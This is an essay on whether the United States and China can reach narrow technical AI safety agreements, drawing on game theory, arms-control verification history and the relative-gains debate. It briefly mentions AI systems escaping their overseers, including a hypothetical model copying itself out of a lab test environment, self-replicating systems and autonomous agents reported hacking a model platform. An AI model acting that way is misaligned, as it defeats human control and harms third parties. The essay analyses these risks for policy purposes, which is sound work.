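# Narrow technical agreements on AI safety between rival nations

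## The rivalry between the United States and China and what AI safety covers

A narrow technical agreement on AI safety is an arrangement between states on one defined safety matter, such as how to warn each other of a serious accident, that leaves their wider disputes unsettled. The most important case is the United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence. Their companies are racing to build the most capable AI systems, and their governments quarrel over trade, computer chips and Taiwan. Since 2023 the two governments have also reached a few understandings about the dangers of AI. Supporters of narrow agreements think more are possible while the competition goes on. Critics reply that no safety matter between rivals stays technical for long, or that the agreements within reach do not address the main danger.

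### What the two governments compete over

The contest is most visible in frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The United States has three leading companies, while China has what Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, calls a rotating cast of dozens. The difference would matter in drafting an agreement, because Beijing would have to hold far more developers to it than Washington would.

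Many of the leading Chinese models are also open-weight. The developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone can then download the model, run it and remove its safety features. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that they are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee considers their release a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and compares it with the spread of cheap network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. It also attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities that developers extracted from American models. The usual method is distillation, training one model on the answers of another.

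The United States puts pressure on China mainly by restricting its access to chips. A frontier model needs a great deal of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), and American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best chips for this. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The purpose is to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for both military and civilian frontier models, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

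The policy has changed direction more than once. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have set up worldwide licensing tiers and controlled the weights of some models. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 Commerce tightened the controls again, this time to cover chips that Chinese firms rent remotely in foreign data centres. The best Nvidia chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, the company's second tier, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent added that Chinese firms have ordered few of them while they try to build their own, and guessed that they are "many years behind". China has leverage too. In 2025 it answered American tariffs with export controls on rare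 earths, minerals that electronics makers need, and supplies to the United States and other countries fell, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

There is less public evidence about military use. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged in 2026 that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy demands and slow responses had held back wide deployment. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carried the CNAS report in Chinese, with an introduction in which the editors told readers that the report's "security threats" serve to lobby the American state into suppressing China. A safety warning from one country can easily look like a competitive move to the other.

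### How far apart the models are in late 2026

Most estimates put China months behind the United States in AI. CNAS estimated a gap of three to twelve months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a lag of up to nine months and expects export controls and an American crackdown on distillation to hinder Chinese labs.

The gap looks smaller in test scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one index. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked fourth on it, three points behind the best American model, according to a report from South Korea (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper with reason to favor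 a low figure, but the Artificial Analysis index also shows a small gap. Neither figure converts neatly into months, since a few points near the top of a benchmark can represent a long lag or a short one.

The situation changed fastest in hacking ability. The evidence comes from evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. One of their benchmarks, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures whether a model can develop a complete working attack when given a software vulnerability. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack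 ability, study shows* (2026).

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated corporate networks in the British institute's December test. Anthropic, the American developer of Mythos 5, restricts access to the model. The July test was different, so the two results are not directly comparable, and matching Mythos 5 at hacking does not mean matching it at everything. Still, a gap that looked wide in the summer had closed on at least one dangerous skill by the end of the year.

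These comparisons cover only models that outsiders could test. Even so, a gap of months makes diplomacy harder, because the United States' lead is small enough that any help to China might erase it, and both governments have reason to worry about what the other's models can do.

### What AI safety covers

Safety between the two states comes down to four kinds of danger, and they do not cross borders in the same way.

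Accidents are harms that nobody intends, such as when a system fails or does something its operator never asked for. A fault in one hospital's software mostly affects that hospital, but the harm crosses borders when an AI agent operates on the open internet or when firms in many countries have downloaded the same flawed model.

Loss of human control means that people can no longer correct or switch off a system that acts against their intentions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that replicates and improves itself without human approval. Such harm would almost inevitably cross borders, since the copies could run on any suitable computer within reach.

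Criminals, terrorists or states could deliberately misuse AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. The harm crosses borders in both cases because networks and infections do. There is already concrete evidence of the cyber risk. In the December tests, K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run. For biology, CNAS cited DeepSeek-R1, an older Chinese model that scored 38.6 percent on a test of virology skills, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent. That score is worrying, though growing a virus takes much more than answering questions about viruses.

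AI safety also covers escalation between armed forces, which involves two countries from the outset. An AI system in a weapon, a warning network or a headquarters might misread the other side's actions, or act faster than commanders can follow, and so start or widen a fight that neither government wanted.

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which the United States and China signed along with other countries, describes many of AI's risks as "inherently international in nature". But facing the same risks does not mean the two governments want the same response. Both would like to keep automated hacking away from criminals, for example, but both also run their own cyber forces.

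### Talks, and what counts as cooperation

Governments can discuss these matters in official talks, where the participants speak for their states and can commit them. Such talks seldom deal with AI alone. Before the Washington summit of September 2026, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the AI discussions together with consultations on the economy and trade. Supporters sometimes defend the talks on competitive grounds rather than safety grounds. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that the talks give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

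Track II dialogues are talks between experts who do not officially represent their governments. Because the participants cannot commit anyone to anything, they can speak more freely. The best-known on AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where prominent Chinese and Western scientists have produced several consensus statements.

The agreements that come out of either sort of meeting vary widely in how much they require of the parties, and Bucknall and colleagues separate three words that diplomats tend to use loosely. Coordination is when parties acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses, with no joint effort to act on it. Collaboration is when parties pursue a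 shared goal jointly, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in a joint testing exercise. Cooperation covers both. Bucknall and colleagues concede that scholars do not agree on these terms, but the distinction is useful. The July evaluation of Kimi K3 was a collaboration between two allies on a rival's model. Nearly everything that Washington and Beijing have agreed on is coordination.

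The two countries are much more entangled outside government. Bucknall and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, including on AI safety, and that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the United States' largest research partner. Most American safety research, however, has no foreign co-author. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field. Official contact between the two governments on AI began later.

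### What the two governments have agreed since 2023

President Trump dislikes the term "AI", and his administration writes "super intelligence" or "SI" instead. The September 2026 agreement therefore exists in two wordings, which use different names for the same dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council announcing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

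- November 2023: both governments sign the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of AI, at a summit in Britain.
- November 2023: Presidents Biden and Xi discuss AI, its first appearance as a topic at a summit between the two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues.
- May 2024: officials meet in Geneva for the first intergovernmental dialogue devoted to AI.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi agree that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
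- May 2026: at a summit in Beijing, the two governments agree to a new round of AI safety talks, as Chow reports.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi, in Washington, agree on a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel, a line for warning each other of serious AI accidents.
- November 2026: Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen, agree that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, by Bessent's account.

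The last entry is based on the American account. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military pledge. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

Nothing on the list limits how capable a model either country may train. Trump made clear after the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dispute over chips also continued despite the friendly words in Shenzhen, as Ng (2026) observed in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

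After returning from that meeting, Bessent said of the understanding on military decisions that "there's nothing to do with competition" in it. In the same remarks, he said that American labs had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. It is hard to hold both views about every safety matter. If a promise to keep humans in military decisions is separate from the rivalry, other safety matters might be too. But safety is part of the rivalry if the best protection is to stay ahead. Can safety be dealt with separately from the rivalry, and if only some of it can, which parts?

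## What makes a question technical and what makes it political

Supporters of narrow agreements answer that rivals can deal with the technical parts of AI safety and leave the political parts alone. Whether that works depends on which of three different properties people mean by "technical".

When people call a question technical, they sometimes mean that it is factual, so two competent experts from opposite sides would reach the same answer with the same data and methods. The force of an underground explosion is an example. Sometimes they mean that the question is aligned, which is when both governments want the same outcome and neither has a reason to push for a different answer. And sometimes they mean only that it is delegated, with engineers and specialist officials handling it while leaders attend to other things.

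The meanings of "political" match those of "technical". A question may be political because it depends on values or priorities that no measurement can supply, because the governments want different answers, or because leaders keep the decision for themselves.

A question can be technical in one way and political in another. In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The question was technical in the sense that both governments wanted the same thing. It was also political, because no experiment could show that humans ought to have that control, and because the two presidents made the agreement in person.

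The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests was the reverse case. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped the size of underground explosions, and seismologists could investigate whether Soviet tests stayed under the cap. The governments still renegotiated how to check this treaty and a companion one from 1982 to 1990, though both sides had observed the two treaties since 1977. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) says the talks produced new procedures, changed attitudes about Soviet compliance, and showed how people can misuse technical arguments to advance a political agenda.

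Research papers on AI cooperation often define "technical" by academic field. Bucknall and colleagues count as technical any research and development in computer science, engineering, mathematics or similar fields that aims to make AI systems safer or easier to govern. This is a reasonable way to limit a paper's scope, but readers can learn little from it about whether rivals can agree. For example, the definition includes work on semiconductors, which Washington and Beijing fight over most.

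### The hope that experts could take over from politicians

The classic case for starting with technical matters comes from David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar who published *A Working Peace System* in 1943. His theory, functionalism, was that states would never agree to a world government but might hand particular jobs, such as running railways or air traffic, to international agencies. The needs of the job would determine each agency's powers and membership, a principle Mitrany called "technical self-determination". As people came to rely on the agencies, borders would matter less and cooperation would spread to new areas, which later scholars called spillover.

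Engineers and planners of the period often shared Mitrany's view, believing that they had a special ability to unite nations by building links between them. The historians Schot and Kaiser call this outlook "technocratic internationalism", according to E-International Relations.

The weakest part of functionalism is Mitrany's assumption that once specialists ran an agency, nobody would contest its policies. Several critics have called this naive and undemocratic, though Theiler (2022) accepts the second criticism only with qualifications. A French reassessment, *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, finds Mitrany's ideas still relevant but objects that they ultimately imply that expert debate can resolve political conflicts.

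Later research cast doubt on the theory. In *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) reviewed early studies of how governments coordinated on technical subjects. In these studies, officials were no more willing to give up autonomy on technical subjects than on security, and they became less willing as they noticed the political drawbacks. Many foreign ministries resisted when technical ministries moved into their areas of responsibility. Haas concluded that, contrary to Mitrany's hopes, outcomes on technical issues differed little from those in ordinary high politics. Even a supposedly technical decision usually involves, in Haas's phrase, "who is to get what in society and at what cost".

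### How experts can change what governments want

Haas still thought that experts mattered, because governments often do not know what their interests are. In the 1970s, for example, no foreign ministry had a natural position on the ozone layer. Experts had to explain that the layer existed, what might be destroying it and what would happen if it thinned.

Haas called the people who do this an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. They gain influence when leaders are uncertain, often after a shock, and ask for advice. The experts interpret the problem for them, and some then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view becomes routine. If the same community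 advises several governments, those governments may come to want compatible things.

The best-known security case is nuclear arms control. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces how a group of American strategists and scientists developed its central ideas. Nobody had experience of a nuclear war, so leaders' expectations depended heavily on theories and models. One of the group's ideas was that a country could make itself less safe by defending its cities. If one side builds missile defences, the other has reason to build more missiles to overcome them, and in a crisis it may fear that the defended side will strike first. On this reasoning, limiting missile defences benefits both sides. The American government adopted these ideas as a basis for negotiation, they spread to the Soviet Union, and the two countries wrote them into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

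If Adler is right, expertise both answered a factual question and helped align the two governments on a matter where they had seemed opposed. That is encouraging for AI, where leaders are also guessing about dangers they have not experienced.

However, the community was a collection of factions with common opponents, and politicians chose which of its ideas to use. Most senior American officers found the theories odd. According to one observer in Adler's notes, Western negotiators often expected to convince their Eastern counterparts "by logical argument", but the treaty came more than a decade after those early talks. Both superpowers may also have welcomed a reason not to pay for expensive defences that might not work.

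Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept of epistemic communities had developed little since 1992 and that most research consisted of single case studies, usually of scientists. Researchers who study one success at a time cannot tell how often experts tried and failed. Haas's volume included a study of the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, in which expert consensus was possible only on matters removed from "the political whirl". Haas also noted that governments tend to decide on political grounds when experts split into camps. AI researchers disagree about how likely loss of control is, so governments can find a qualified adviser for almost any position.

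### Choosing a standard when each side has a favourite

Experts can therefore affect what governments want. Two small games show what two governments can still disagree about when both know what they want and understand the facts.

In the first game, two states must each adopt a technical standard, A or B. They benefit only if they choose the same one. In each cell, the first number is State 1's payoff and the second is State 2's.

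| | State 2 adopts A | State 2 adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 adopts A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **State 1 adopts B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both states prefer either standard to none. Once they have settled on one, neither has a reason to leave, so they don't need inspectors. If they had chosen A, for example, State 2 would reduce its payoff from 2 to 0 by abandoning it unilaterally. They disagree only beforehand, because State 1 wants A and State 2 wants B. This is distributional conflict, a dispute over which of several mutually beneficial agreements to choose.

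Disagreement over which standard to use can leave both states worse off than giving in would. Suppose they choose without consulting each other, and each picks its own favourite 60 percent of the time. At that rate, neither can do better by picking its favourite more or less often, given what the other does. They match only 48 percent of the time, and each gets 1.2 on average, less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's favourite. Deciding by coin toss would give each of them 2.5 on average, and so would trading this standard for another one later.

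Experts can check whether failing to match is really as bad as 0, or look for a third standard that gives both sides 3. They can also make one option the obvious one to settle on, which Haas counted among the things epistemic communities do. But they cannot work out which state deserves the 3. An engineer who says that A is "technically better" may be correct about its performance and still be promoting State 1's interests.

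Bargaining power usually decides the outcome. If State 1 instead gets 1.5 when the standards fail to match, perhaps because its home market is large enough to manage alone, it risks only 0.5 by holding out for A. State 2 risks 2 by refusing A, so State 1 is in a better position to wait. The essay *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes* (2024), which uses the traditional name for this game, draws a similar lesson from the political scientist Jack Knight: arguments that people will find good arrangements without direction work best when people do not mind which arrangement they get, or when differences in power are negligible.

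In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner examined how states dealt with radio and television broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the Earth from a distance, usually by satellite). All four subjects look technical, but states set up international rules only for the spectrum and telecommunications, where they needed one another and power was fairly even. In broadcasting and remote sensing, states disagreed about basic principles, power was very uneven, and the strong states did as they pleased.

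Krasner also found that the same subject can become more contentious over time. Allocating the radio spectrum caused little conflict before the 1970s, and telecommunications caused little before the 1980s, because states mainly wanted to avoid outcomes that were bad for everyone. New technologies then changed who had power and who stood to gain, and the disputes became much sharper. A safety standard that nobody minds in 2026 could likewise become a contest for advantage once it determines whose models sell abroad. Krasner thought every state would have been worse off without rules, but that power explained the content of those rules better than knowledge did.

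### Keeping a promise when cheating pays

The second game is a prisoner's dilemma. Two states have promised to observe a limit, and each can keep the promise or secretly break it.

| | State 2 keeps it | State 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 keeps it** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State 1 cheats** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint (3 each) to none (1 each), so they have no reason to argue over which agreement to choose. But each gains by cheating, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival cheats. If both reason this way, both end up with 1.

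Expertise looks far more useful here. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheating state with probability *d*, and that the agreement then collapses before the cheat gains anything, leaving both states with 1. Cheating against an honest rival is now worth 4 − 3*d* on average. Keeping the promise is worth 3, so it is the better choice when *d* is above one third. With these numbers, engineers could save the agreement by building a detector that works 40 percent of the time.

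This result depends on a secret lead in the forbidden technology being worth 4, though. If it were worth 10, the expected payoff from cheating would be 10 − 9*d*, and the inspectors would need to succeed more than 78 percent of the time. Inspection thorough enough to reach 78 percent might also expose secrets. If that lowered each state's payoff by 2.5, keeping the agreement would yield only 0.5, and both states would be better off without one.

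Experts can estimate *d*, but they have no special authority over the value of a secret lead, which depends on what the rival would do with it and how much danger a country should accept. So "how much verification is enough?" is a political question even when every instrument works as promised. The phrase comes from arms control. *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (Krass, 1985) distinguishes this question from the technological question of what monitoring can detect. Krass thought that the political question had no general answer, so governments would have to negotiate one for each agreement. He also warned that states, like individuals, tend to use evidence to reinforce the attitudes they already have. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, observes that judgements of whether a treaty is verifiable vary with assumptions about the other side's motives, the military value of cheating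 and the possible responses to it.

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990) argued in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* that judging whether others are cooperating is "a political problem in its own right". Governments agreed on ways to check nuclear test limits when the important players, at home and abroad, wanted an accord and were willing to accept the drawbacks of checking. Opponents could use the real difficulties of verification to block an accord. Gallagher's history ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete test ban was not an American priority even if it could be verified satisfactorily, so better seismology would not have changed the administration's position.

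Governments can also accept less checking than their experts would like. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) points out that when officials conclude that effective verification is impossible, the president and Congress still have to decide whether to go ahead with an agreement. It gives the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the US Senate approved anyway.

Krasner thought states could solve problems of this second type through "cleverness", while distributional conflicts call for power. Gallagher's evidence suggests that he overestimated what cleverness can do. Even specialists don't separate the technical from the political cleanly. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from VCDNP, a Vienna centre that trains diplomats, divides the skills that verification requires into technical and political ones. It counts making sure that a system is "acceptable to all parties" as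 a technical skill, although this is surely a large part of the politics.

### Three hard cases from AI

An incident channel like the one Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 needs a definition of an AI incident, or each government will decide for itself what to report. Applying the definition is mostly a factual matter, since investigators can establish whether an AI agent shut down a power station and for how long. Writing it is harder. Suppose a model copies itself out of a lab's test environment, and staff catch it within an hour, before it does any harm. A safety engineer would want to report that, because people learn from near misses. A security official would object that the report would show the rival what the model can do, and that the country with the stronger models would give away more.

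The governments also disagree about what counts as harm. Chinese rules treat it as a safety failure when a chatbot produces banned political speech, while American law mostly protects such speech. And no intelligence service will report its own hacking operations as incidents, however much damage they do. The two governments' interests overlap on severe accidents that cross borders. Engineers could probably define those, but each extension of the definition would bring in a new dispute.

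A labelling standard for AI-generated content is close to the game with standards A and B. Since September 2025 China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data. Many Western companies support a different system, C2PA, which attaches a signed record of where a file came from. If the systems cannot read each other's labels, a fake labelled in one country may look unlabelled in the other. Engineers can test which labels survive when an image is cropped or compressed, but tests cannot settle how much a label should reveal about the person who made the content, which matters a great deal to a dissident. Whichever side gives way also has to rebuild its software, which is worse still for a government that cares about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rival.

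Here, however, engineers could make failing to agree much less harmful than the 0 in the table implies, because a file can carry two labels and software could translate between them. That lowers the stakes and removes some of the pressure to settle. Neither measure prevents cheating, because a government that spreads fake videos abroad would like everyone's fakes labelled except its own. The prisoner's dilemma is the better model for that problem.

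The question of how much risk should stop a developer from releasing a model is the most political of the three, although it looks the most scientific. Suppose both governments accept a study finding that a release would raise the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. They still have to decide whether the model's benefits justify the extra risk, and those benefits may go to people in a different country from the one where an attack cuts off the electricity.

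Both games apply here too. The governments would first have to choose a threshold, and a strict rule for open-weight models would fall mainly on Chinese companies. They would then have to keep to it, even though each could gain customers and influence by releasing a model that its rival held back. Agreeing on a test is much easier than agreeing on a threshold. Washington and Beijing could agree on Kimi K3's exact score in the July hacking test and still disagree about whether a model with that score is too dangerous to publish.

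## The argument for narrow agreements, premise by premise

Two governments that cannot agree on which models are too dangerous to publish might still cooperate on something smaller. The argument that they should do so has four premises:

1. Some AI failures would hurt both rivals, whoever caused them.
2. A safer rival is worth more to a state than the advantage the rival gains from the help.
3. The two sides can share the safety measure without giving away capabilities or secrets.
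4. The agreement can hold while the rivalry continues.

"Help" here includes a technique, a warning or a common rule. If all four premises are true of a measure, both governments have reason to agree on it, even if they distrust each other and their relations don't otherwise improve.

The premises have to be true of the same measure. A shared glossary of AI terms would be easy to agree on and would survive most disputes, but it would make hardly anyone safer. A method for controlling a very powerful system might be very valuable but impossible to share safely. Defending the first premise with one kind of example and the third with another can easily make the argument look stronger than it is.

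Defenders on both sides tend to stress one or two of the premises. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that the proposed incident channel does not require the two sides to trust each other first, only to acknowledge "the existence of shared vulnerabilities".

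Bucknall and colleagues come closer to making the whole argument. They suggest that a state could share a technique that reliably stops AI systems from copying and improving themselves without approval, if sharing it lowered global risk and revealed nothing sensitive. But a government deciding whether to help a rival will consider its own risk before the world's, and will also consider what the rival would gain.

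Reasoning alone can settle only part of the argument. The first premise is close to conceptual, since anyone who accepts that a program might copy itself across the internet has to accept that it might cross a border, but judging how likely that is requires evidence. Reasoning can establish what the second premise compares, but the quantities have to come from evidence and, in one case, from political judgement. The last two premises are factual claims about particular measures and governments.

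### Failures that would hurt both sides

Developers have lost control of dangerous technology before. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) points out that criminals stole and used cyberweapons that the American government had developed, and that pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times. AI has already produced a milder case. Lim and Kok report that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers from many countries, including China, publish their models.

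One objection is that an accident can reach both countries and still hurt one far more than the other. If a faulty trading system ruined mainly Chinese banks, a cold-blooded American strategist might count that as a gain. Most AI accidents probably are lopsided in this way, because the developer's own customers are the most exposed. Supporters can reply that they mean only severe failures that no border would stop, such as an engineered epidemic or a system that nobody can switch off. That reply seems logically sound to me, but it makes the argument depend on failures nobody has experienced, and the two governments may not agree that they are realistic.

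A shared danger also does not guarantee shared caution. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller thought that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. The calculations behind this fear were flawed, but Stafford and colleagues note that some worry persisted until the first test in 1945, which the physicists carried out anyway. The United States had built the bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building one.

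*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* found a similar pressure in an experiment.

The 2026 study put players in an idealised AI race in which unsafe development was faster. Players based their choices on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Governments may not behave like volunteers in a game, but the result suggests that convincing both governments of the danger would not be enough, because each would also have to believe that reducing it is worth what the other side gains.

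### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

A safety technique that protects both countries might also improve the rival's AI. Scholars of international relations have long argued about how much a rival's gains should matter. In the 1980s, liberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane held that states could cooperate without a world government because each mainly wants to be better off than it would otherwise be. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Grieco replied that they had misunderstood realism, the theory that insecurity drives what states do. He argued that states depend on their own strength because no authority protects them from one another, and that they are therefore "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities" (quoted by the Open University). On this view, a state will refuse a deal that would bring it large gains if its partner would gain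 more.

Grieco also expressed the idea as a formula. Let *V* be the state's own gain, *W* its partner's gain, and *k* its sensitivity to the gap between them. The deal is then worth

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, noticed that this formula is less pessimistic than Grieco's prose. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and *k* is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state should accept, whereas under Grieco's verbal rule it would refuse.

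Lieshout's more serious objection was that Grieco ignored the status quo. A state may hate that an ally gains far more from an alliance than it does, and still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Supporters of narrow agreements treat uncontrolled AI as that enemy, but the comparison works only for governments that believe the threat is real.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains do obstruct cooperation between two states, but much less if the underlying problem is not a prisoner's dilemma. The two games in the previous section illustrate why. Suppose each state now subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own:

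- In the choice between standards A and B, the state that gives way gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. That still beats the 0 it would get from failing to match, so agreement remains possible.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping the promise is now worth 1.5, and cheating is worth 4 − 3.5*d*, where *d* is the chance that inspectors catch the cheat. They must now succeed more than 71 percent of the time, up from 33 percent, because an undetected cheat also leaves its rival with nothing.

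Snidal also found that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. A state that falls slightly behind its partner may pull ahead of everyone outside the deal. This effect is limited in AI, where there are two main competitors at the frontier.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objected that the two camps had drawn different conclusions from different assumptions about what states want. Powell instead linked a state's concern for relative gains to the constraints it faces. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, compares this with economics, where firms seek profit in every kind of market but behave differently because the markets differ. How much a state cares about its relative position depends on its security, including whether attack is easier than defence.

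Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated one another in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the realist argument, and thought Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons to worry about relative gains. Snidal answered with another proof that the problem shrinks as more states take part.

Powell's approach is the most useful for AI because its answer can vary from one measure to another. A state should care about a rival's gain when the rival could use it for coercion or attack before the state could catch up. If Chinese chatbots became better at refusing to explain how to make a bomb, Beijing would gain little that it could use against the United States. It could gain more from a better way of finding software flaws, or from AI that could locate an opponent's nuclear weapons. Stafford and colleagues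 warn that such AI might let a state destroy those weapons before the opponent could retaliate.

Some people consider almost any Chinese gain dangerous. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a safety slowdown in September 2026, but Lim and Kok also quote him as writing that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger". George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told them that China sees the American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

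Miller would say the mindset is correct about anything worth fighting over. When two states divide territory or access to a market, a larger share for one leaves less for the other. Avoiding an epidemic is different, because neither country gets more protection by leaving the other with less.

### The comparison in numbers

An invented example can show how these considerations fit together. All the figures are illustrative and cover one year.

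A state is considering whether to help its rival make an AI system safer. Help would cut the rival's risk of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The accident would do 500 units of harm to the helper, so the help saves it 0.01 × 500 = 5 on average. But the rival also gains 4 in capability, and leaked secrets cost the helper 1. Let *w* be the weight the helper puts on each unit of the rival's gain. Helping pays if

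5 > 4*w* + 1

At *w* = 0, the helper does not mind the rival's progress. At *w* = 1, it minds each unit of that progress as much as losing a unit itself, and helping no longer leaves it better off. The table shows what happens when the weight or the harm changes.

| Harm to the helper from an accident | *w* | Benefit | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
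| 500 | 1.5 | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | −2.5 |
| 5,000 | 1.5 | 50 | 7 | +43 |

How much harm an official expects from an AI accident can matter more than how they view the rival. An official who thinks the worst accident would take websites offline for a few days will reject the help, even if they are fairly relaxed about China. One who expects something like a pandemic may accept it while regarding China as a serious threat. The two could argue about Beijing's intentions even though their disagreement about the help comes from how dangerous they think AI is.

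Grieco's formula is somewhat stricter because it counts everything the rival gains, including its own safety. If the rival would also lose 500 in the accident, it gains 5 from lower risk and 4 in capability, for a total of 9. The helper gains 4 after subtracting the leak. The deal is therefore worth 4 − 5*k* to the helper, and it stops being worthwhile at *k* = 0.8. Whether to count the rival's safety against the deal depends on a judgement about what makes a rival threatening.

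An exchange is easier to justify than a gift. If the rival offers equally useful help in return, the helper also gains 4 in capability. The condition becomes 9 > 4*w* + 1, so helping is worthwhile when *w* is below 2. But the leading country can usually teach its rival more than it can learn in return.

The rival's progress may not even make a disaster more likely. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, two states race to deploy a technology that could harm both. Each can deploy a powerful but dangerous version, deploy a weaker and safer one, or wait until it knows more. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, tends to hold back, so helping it catch up raises the shared risk. But a hostile state that is only a little behind has a chance of winning if it cuts corners. If it catches up, it has less reason to cut them, and the shared risk falls.

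China is months behind and under export controls, so it looks more like the second case, and 4*w* may overstate the harm from helping. Its progress can still harm the United States, since a state can avoid a shared disaster and still lose the contest.

Holding a rival back can also reduce safety. Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, observed that denying countries nuclear materials makes those that defy the ban more likely to build unsafe arsenals. Outsiders must then choose whether to condemn the new nuclear power, attack it or help it make its weapons safer.

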